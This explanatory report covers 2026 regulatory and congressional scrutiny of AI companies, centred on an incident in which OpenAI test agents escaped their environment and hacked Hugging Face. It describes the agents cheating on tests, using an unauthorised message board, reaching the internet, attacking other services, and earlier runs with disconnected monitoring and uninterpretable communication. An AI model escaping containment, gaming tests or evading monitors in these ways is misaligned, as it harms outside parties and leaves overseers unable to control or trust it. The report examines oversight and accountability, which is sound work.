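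The FTC hasn't published its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that they existed, but the agency declined to say more, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Anthropic had to disclose the investigation to its investors, so its stock market filing became one of the few official descriptions of it. The filing listed consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security as the subjects, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

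OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", as quoted in The Next Web's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). Then, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or any findings since. That isn't surprising after less than two months, because the agency took 16 months between confirming its Facebook investigation and announcing the settlement.

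### Is the government singling out Anthropic?

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also said it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The filing doesn't name President Trump, who had mocked Dario Amodei as a "perfect little angel" the month before.

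Ferguson of the FTC has said that AI systems shouldn't be released if they aren't safe, and has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. The FTC's stated reasons for its investigation have nothing to do with Anthropic's politics. An official told the New York Post that existing law is sufficient and that the investigation shouldn't threaten American dominance in AI (relayed in 杨, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*). "We're not telling them to stop," the official said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*).

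The best test is to see who else has received demands:

| Recipient | Demand for documents | Demand for testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 14 October | Yes, 26 October |
| OpenAI | Yes, 14 October | Not confirmed |
| METR, the nonprofit evaluator | Planned, according to an official | Planned, according to an official |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI | None confirmed | Not confirmed |

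The document demands don't support Anthropic's complaint, because OpenAI received one of about the same length on the same day. Both companies had also reported that their agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems, which would be an innocent reason to start with them.

The testimony demands are harder to interpret. Curi wrote that the government's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning, but the same article reports that people at other AI companies had also received demands. The FTC's spokesperson wouldn't name them. The case for selective treatment is weak if they work at OpenAI and Google, but much stronger if they are only one or two junior employees elsewhere.

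The demands for testimony went out on the day Anthropic published its filing. That timing proves little, even if it looks pointed, because Anthropic largely chose the date. The warning isn't strong evidence either, because a company preparing to sell shares has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of.

Anthropic has better evidence of hostility from other parts of the government. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a label the company is fighting in court, and Fortune (2026) wrote in June that the federal government had blacklisted it twice. This makes political motives at the FTC more plausible but doesn't show that they drove this investigation. The FTC is also less independent of the White House than it was, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 and Ferguson now co-chairs the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

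Ferguson's own remarks are more worrying. He has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. According to 杨's account of a Fox News interview, Ferguson was talking about two companies. When a regulator criticises the political arguments of companies he is investigating, it is reasonable to ask whether those arguments are part of the reason for the investigation. If they are, OpenAI seems to be as much a target as Anthropic.

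*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR alongside the two companies, although METR doesn't sell a chatbot. METR may simply be a useful witness, since it has tested both companies' models. But outside evaluators depend on companies for access, and companies may be less willing to grant it if what evaluators learn can end up with the FTC.

Courts can stop an investigation that punishes speech. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Musk's social network. Anthropic would need similar evidence of retaliation to block an FTC demand, and the FTC's interest in the company's safety incidents would be a strong counterargument.

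Another concern is that the FTC started with the companies that had disclosed the most. If only companies that disclose incidents are investigated, others will be tempted to look less carefully for them. The obvious remedy is to require all companies to report incidents.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US state law to impose safety disclosure on frontier developers as a group. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

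- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report, which is much like a system card, by the time they release a new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
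- give that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework.

The last rule could affect what leaders say in interviews. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so Amodei can keep giving his personal estimate of the chance of disaster. But if an executive said "We ran every test our framework requires" when the company had skipped one, the company could face a penalty, even if nobody had bought shares because of the statement.

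SB 53 would also have left less room for argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to the public weeks before publishing a model card. The law lets companies delay the report if they share a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that would be hard to argue about a free public launch.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might therefore not count, and the state could first learn about it from the news. The public will see reported incidents only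 in anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine alone is unlikely to deter the company. A public finding that it had lied about safety would probably hurt it more.

The best-known alleged violation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the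 framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have taken any public action.

This dispute shows a weakness in the law. Companies write the rules they have to follow, and vague rules are harder to violate than precise ones. In February, Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause training, a promise that California could have enforced.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main improvement over California's law is that companies will have to report safety incidents faster, within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

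Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so AI companies still have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much more power. Its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, which had roughly $13 billion in revenue in 2025, 3% would be about $390 million.

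| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from January 2027 | Yes, though models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
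| Who can impose or seek it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Public enforcement | None known | None possible yet | No fines known |

The voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cyberattack connected to their model, whether or not anyone was injured. It therefore covers the kind of incident that California's definition seems to miss. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

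Disclosures required by European law may also provide the information about training data that Murati didn't. Companies must publish a summary of their training data, including a list of the largest websites they scraped. Describing it only as "publicly available data" is not enough. For an older model the summary may not appear until August 2027, but a reporter can already ask why a company won't release it early.

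Most of what companies give the Commission stays confidential, as it does at the FTC. Regulators will learn more under the Act than the public will, except where it requires publication.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Companies may leave information out of their reports to regulators, so these laws also depend on employees who can point out the omissions. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for concerns and give the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

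The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have qualified. The protection applies to reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to the press, so it would not have helped Kelsey Piper's sources. A broader California law protects any employee who reports suspected illegal conduct to the government, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal.

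Federal protection for whistleblowers is patchier. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. SEC rules forbid this even at private companies, and the agency can pay informants a share of large penalties. But the rules cover only concerns that involve securities law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers specifically, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

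Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It also protects some who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or there is imminent danger. This is probably the strongest protection available, but most people who build frontier models work in the United States.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can act under their states' consumer protection laws, many of which allow penalties for a first offence. In California the maximum is usually $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a company misled many people.

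State attorneys general have been quicker to sue than the FTC. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary court order against OpenAI, arguing that the company's safety measures were inadequate. Walker noted that the request cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Unlike a newspaper, a court could order OpenAI to explain that number.

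On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, asking for better safeguards against chatbots that encourage delusions. In January 2026, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexual images of women and children.

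Some of this is politics, since most attorneys general are elected and suing a technology company is popular. But officials from both parties have taken part, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss the cases as partisan.

Attorneys general probably got their most useful concessions without suing. OpenAI began as a charity, so in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to restructure. This gave them leverage that few other questioners have had. They agreed that October, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions on how it would be run. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board kept the power to halt a model's release, and directors had to put the company's mission ahead of profit when deciding safety questions.

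On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of poor results in safety tests. Because of the conditions, reporters can also ask precisely whether the committee ordered the cancellation or Altman made the decision himself.

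## One incident under several kinds of scrutiny: the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed them to do it. Over the next few months, reporters, both houses of Congress, a UN panel, the Federal Trade Commission and a plaintiff in California took an interest in the breach, so we can compare what each found out about it.

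### July: the first disclosures

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had contacted law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. The next day it published a short account (OpenAI, 2026), and Altman wrote on social media that "we had a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

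OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The public would have known about the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing, though perhaps not who was behind it.

OpenAI was slow to release further details. At a round table with reporters on 23 July, Greg Brockman, its president, dodged questions by saying that the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune (2026). An unfinished investigation is a good reason not to explain why something happened, but a weaker one for not listing the victims found so far. On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its account of the breach. One disclosed that the agents had also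 got into four accounts on four other services. The headline of Forlini (2026) contrasted this update with Hugging Face's report: *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

Altman went to Washington the next day. He met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno, mainly to talk about OpenAI's upcoming models. He told reporters they had discussed the hack "a little bit" (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). Senators may get franker answers in private, but there is no public transcript, so nobody else can compare what Altman told them with what OpenAI published later.

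Altman had been more informative in an episode of the podcast *Invest Like the Best* released on 28 July, where he said OpenAI had "paused training" after detecting the incident. House members later quoted this back to him and asked whether the pause covered every model and how OpenAI had decided that it was safe to resume.

### August: two reports and 23 questions

Serious pressure from Congress began on 31 July, when the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman about how OpenAI secures its tests. The same day, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked for a full investigation in an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues sent a letter with 23 questions, many in several parts (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

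OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the summary, OpenAI admitted that an internal team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI fixed that problem and resumed the tests, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

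On the same day, two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

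OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week after his deadline, mostly by pointing him to these reports and other published material. In his follow-up letter, Casar listed what he thought was still missing. The table compares some of the original questions with what OpenAI had said by then.

| Question on 10 August | What OpenAI had said by 2 September | Did it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI learn of the breach, and did Hugging Face detect it first? | An alert on 19 July led to the discovery, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | Yes |
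| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, "Internal Model 1" | Mostly |
| How often have models reached the internet from tests without permission? | A footnote mentions earlier activity in May and June | No; it gave no count |
| What happened in earlier tests in which, according to Reuters, monitoring systems had come to be disconnected? | Nothing | No |
| How did OpenAI classify these models under its safety framework, and were the required safeguards in place? | The tests ran with reduced safeguards | No; it gave no classification |
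| Has OpenAI shared information with law enforcement or any government agency? | The reply names none | No |
| Will OpenAI guarantee that this can't happen again? | It described new safeguards | No; it gave no guarantee |

Some of these demands were unreasonable. No honest company could guarantee that a similar incident will never happen, and releasing the complete logs, as Casar requested, could have exposed security flaws that other companies hadn't yet fixed. But OpenAI could have supplied a count, a classification or the name of an agency without revealing anything dangerous. The House members also asked so many questions at once that OpenAI could easily refer them to a pile of documents. A letter with only the unanswered questions would have made the gaps much more obvious. Casar in effect sent one on 2 September, with a deadline of 15 September, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published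 a further reply.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts and found incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Anthropic later added a fourth incident to its original three, which suggests that the first count was incomplete, and no outsider has repeated the search. Still, Anthropic reported the number of incidents and the number of transcripts searched, about 141,000. OpenAI had written only of "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's accounts, so readers can't tell how common the problem was or how hard the company had looked.

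### September: the press and the Senate

On 3 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day and disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, meaning people would find its reasoning harder to follow.

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman six days later. His letter, Blumenthal (2026), cites the Times article, and *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), a press release from his office, names that article as the prompt for his questions. He also cited outside researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

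Blumenthal asked seven questions, most of them specific enough that the answers could be checked. For example, he asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee first heard about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. The committee's members could confirm or contradict the answers. He also asked why OpenAI had released a model "knowing that it was more capable of evading accountability", which was less useful because it invites the company to dispute the premise. It would have been better to ask which tests of the model's monitorability OpenAI ran, what it found, and who approved the release.

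Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter dated the same day. He asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and requested internal communications. According to the Deccan Chronicle, he accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour.

Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, points out that the evidence for recklessness comes from OpenAI itself. That is largely right, but the evidence is incomplete. Recklessness normally means that someone knew about a risk and went ahead anyway. According to OpenAI, the team that saw the behaviour in May did not include the leaders who responded in July. If so, the company had the warning, but the people who restarted the tests may not have understood it. Casar adds that OpenAI's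 security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, which makes it harder to believe that nobody in charge had reason to worry. The internal messages Hawley requested could show who knew what, so they matter more than another written explanation.

OpenAI gave the same statement to several reporters who asked about the senators' letters. "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", it said in part, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's deadlines have passed, and nobody appears to have published any answers from OpenAI to either senator. So the public can compare OpenAI's answers with the questions only in Casar's case.

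As a subcommittee chair, Hawley had a more realistic route to a subpoena than Casar or Blumenthal. He will lose that advantage in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, and Casar and Blumenthal will be in a much better position to insist on answers if they still want them.

### Did OpenAI limit the independent audit?

Blumenthal, Hawley and Casar all said that OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation. The investigators' report confirms this. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The formal scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but they concentrated on the last week. In a post the day after the report, Greenblatt (2026) described that week as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Blumenthal therefore overstated the restriction slightly when he said the investigators got only a single week of data, but his main point is still correct.

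Wijk and colleagues had much more freedom in other respects. They took no payment from OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and published numbers that made the incident look far worse than before. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated at the top that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. They wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". The published findings support that praise, though evaluators have a reason to be polite to companies that let them in.

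Hawley's complaint about redactions concerns OpenAI's own technical report, so the investigators' statement doesn't answer it. The investigators didn't see that report before publication or check its claims.

OpenAI's reply to the senators is also probably true, but it doesn't address the charge that the company limited an outside audit. OpenAI did investigate at length, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and its report was detailed. A company can do all of that and still limit an outside audit. In its defence, OpenAI could have said that its investigation was still going on and that a narrow scope let the outsiders publish quickly.

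The main problem is that the scope covered what the agents did in July but left out the earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI handled the warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Outsiders therefore checked the agents' behaviour but not the decisions of the people responsible for them. These limits protected OpenAI's managers, though there is no evidence that the company intended this.

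*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley faulted OpenAI for not giving the auditors more details and resources. Congress could make a more specific request for a second investigation by the same people, starting in May and including the decision to resume testing.

### The UN panel, a lawsuit and the hearing

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the facts in the brief had already appeared in the August reports. The panel added its judgement that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. Because the panel has no financial stake in OpenAI, its judgement carries more weight than the company's own description of the breach as a "warning shot". The brief also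 reached governments that might not have read a technical report.

Eight days later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. It alleged that the breach violated the state's computer access law and asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. It didn't ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

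LASST may struggle to show it has the right to sue, because California's computer-access law gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computers. Hugging Face would have a much easier case. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies have worked together since. If LASST can establish its right to sue, its lawyers could demand the documents that OpenAI hasn't given Congress. Those documents may be more useful to the public than an order to obey existing law.

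Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. Altman also planned to miss an Australian Senate inquiry into AI, as did Dario Amodei, although Anthropic had asked for another date (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). Two months earlier, Altman had met privately with American senators.

Without Altman, the senators had to question outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, repeated the main findings of the August investigation and explained that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended independent checks throughout a model's development. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people can't interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months."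 He meant that researchers had seen this in an OpenAI model the year before.

These witnesses could explain the danger better than most executives, and they had less reason to play it down. But none of them could say why OpenAI resumed its tests in July. Part of the hearing was also a debate about whether slowing down would let China take the lead, a question that matters for legislation but has little to do with who was responsible for the breach.

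On liability, Hawley proposed "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws on negligence and defective products might apply, but that criminal laws usually require proof of a person's intent. He suggested strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for companies whose agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach might not qualify even under Ohm's proposal, since nobody was hurt and a site for sharing AI models probably isn't critical infrastructure.

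### Who made each fact public

| Date | New fact | Who made it public | Had OpenAI disclosed it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | No |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI | Yes |
| 28 July | The agents had got into four accounts on other services | OpenAI | Yes, though Politico reported a second attack the same day |
| By 29 July | A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, was among the victims | Reuters | No; its update the day before had not named the services |
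| By 10 August | Earlier tests had included cases of disconnected monitoring | Reuters | No; Casar wrote in September that it had neither confirmed nor denied this |
| 26 August | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May | OpenAI | Yes |
| 26 August | About 700 agents had joined the attack | METR and Redwood | Apparently not before that day |
| 26–27 August | The outside investigation had focused on a week that OpenAI chose | METR and Redwood | No, but it had agreed to let them publish their terms |
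| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor | OpenAI | Yes |
| By 9 September | Agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on a German website | Outside researchers | No, according to Blumenthal |

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the warning signs in May, because outsiders might never have found them. Most of what outsiders discovered on their own had left traces on somebody else's computers. To learn about events inside OpenAI, the public depended on the company, people who talked to reporters, or investigators the company had let in.

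No legislator appears in the table. Members of Congress mostly worked from facts that reporters, researchers and the companies had already published. Their letters were still valuable because they turned scattered reports into specific questions and identified those OpenAI hadn't answered. The Times article contained less new information than Blumenthal's letter implies, at least about the dates, which METR and Redwood had published a week earlier. But the article got a senator's attention, and it isn't clear that the earlier technical report had.

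### What changed

Amodei published his call for slower development in September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that democracies can slow down only so much while they feel a need to stay ahead of China, and that more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work.

None of these statements committed a company to a particular speed. The firm promise, made by Amodei and then Altman, was to give outside evaluators access, and both companies soon took steps towards keeping it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with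 four organisations. The table compares their terms with those of the August investigation.

| | August investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Assessors at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Six days at the company, with a scope limited to one incident | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
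| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, except the broad scope and terms | Narrow redactions only | Confidential information |
| Control over publication | METR and Redwood published their own report, after OpenAI's feedback | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger, because "narrow" redactions should cover less than "confidential information", which could mean almost anything inside a company. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, while OpenAI is working with more organisations. A lot depends on how the companies use these powers. The August report opened with a statement telling readers whether the company had removed anything important, a simple safeguard that would be worth keeping.

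The agreed scopes at OpenAI could also recreate the problem from August. If the company and an assessor must agree on what the assessor may examine, OpenAI might again exclude its own managers' decisions. A reporter could ask each of the four organisations, "If you learn of a serious incident tomorrow, can you investigate it from the beginning without OpenAI's permission?"

A bank examiner who finds a serious problem can also go to a government regulator with the power to restrict the bank's business. METR can publish a report, but the published terms don't seem to let it stop anything.

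### Why the companies opened up

The breach itself was probably the main cause, but it doesn't explain why the companies chose these steps or why they announced them in September.

OpenAI promised a technical report on 24 July and announced its work with METR and Redwood on 29 July, both before the House sent its letters, so Congress did not prompt the first outside investigation. Public pressure may have helped, since reporters had questioned Brockman the day before OpenAI promised the report, and executives elsewhere in the industry were also asking for more detail. OpenAI also had its own reasons to investigate, because the agents had broken into its network as well as Hugging Face's.

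The idea of letting evaluators in also predates September. Soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' investigations, according to The Decoder. The August exercise showed that outsiders could read an AI company's internal records and publish what they found without obvious serious harm to the company. OpenAI's August summary, published two weeks before Coxon resigned, included the phrase "pacing capabilities when needed". Mills reported that the breach had already led OpenAI to slow the release of one of its models.

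This fits better with the idea that some people inside the companies already wanted outside checks and a slower pace, and that the events of September made it easier to say so, than with the idea that public pressure that month forced the companies to change their minds. Coxon's resignation and senior colleagues' responses probably affected the timing, since Amodei published his call within days. But a few days is a short time to plan permanent access for outsiders, so Anthropic may have been working on it already.

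The Senate's influence is harder to judge. Blumenthal did not ask for embedded evaluators in his letter, nor did Hawley in the public parts of his. But the two senators had introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers of advanced AI submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment, and Blumenthal argued for mandatory audits in his letter. Companies that expect compulsory inspections have a good reason to offer voluntary ones first, on terms they help to write. By November the Federal Trade Commission was also demanding documents from both companies, which would have strengthened that incentive for OpenAI, but the demands came too late to explain the promises in September.

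Competition probably also mattered. Altman made his promise after Amodei did, and refusing so soon after the breach would have looked bad. In this case, rivalry between the companies may have increased openness.

Internal records could show how much weight each of these explanations deserves. So could Amodei's and Altman's answers if an interviewer asked them, "When did your company first discuss giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and who was against it?" If the discussions began before Coxon resigned on 8 September, the resignation and the senators' letters could have sped up the decision but could not have started the discussions.
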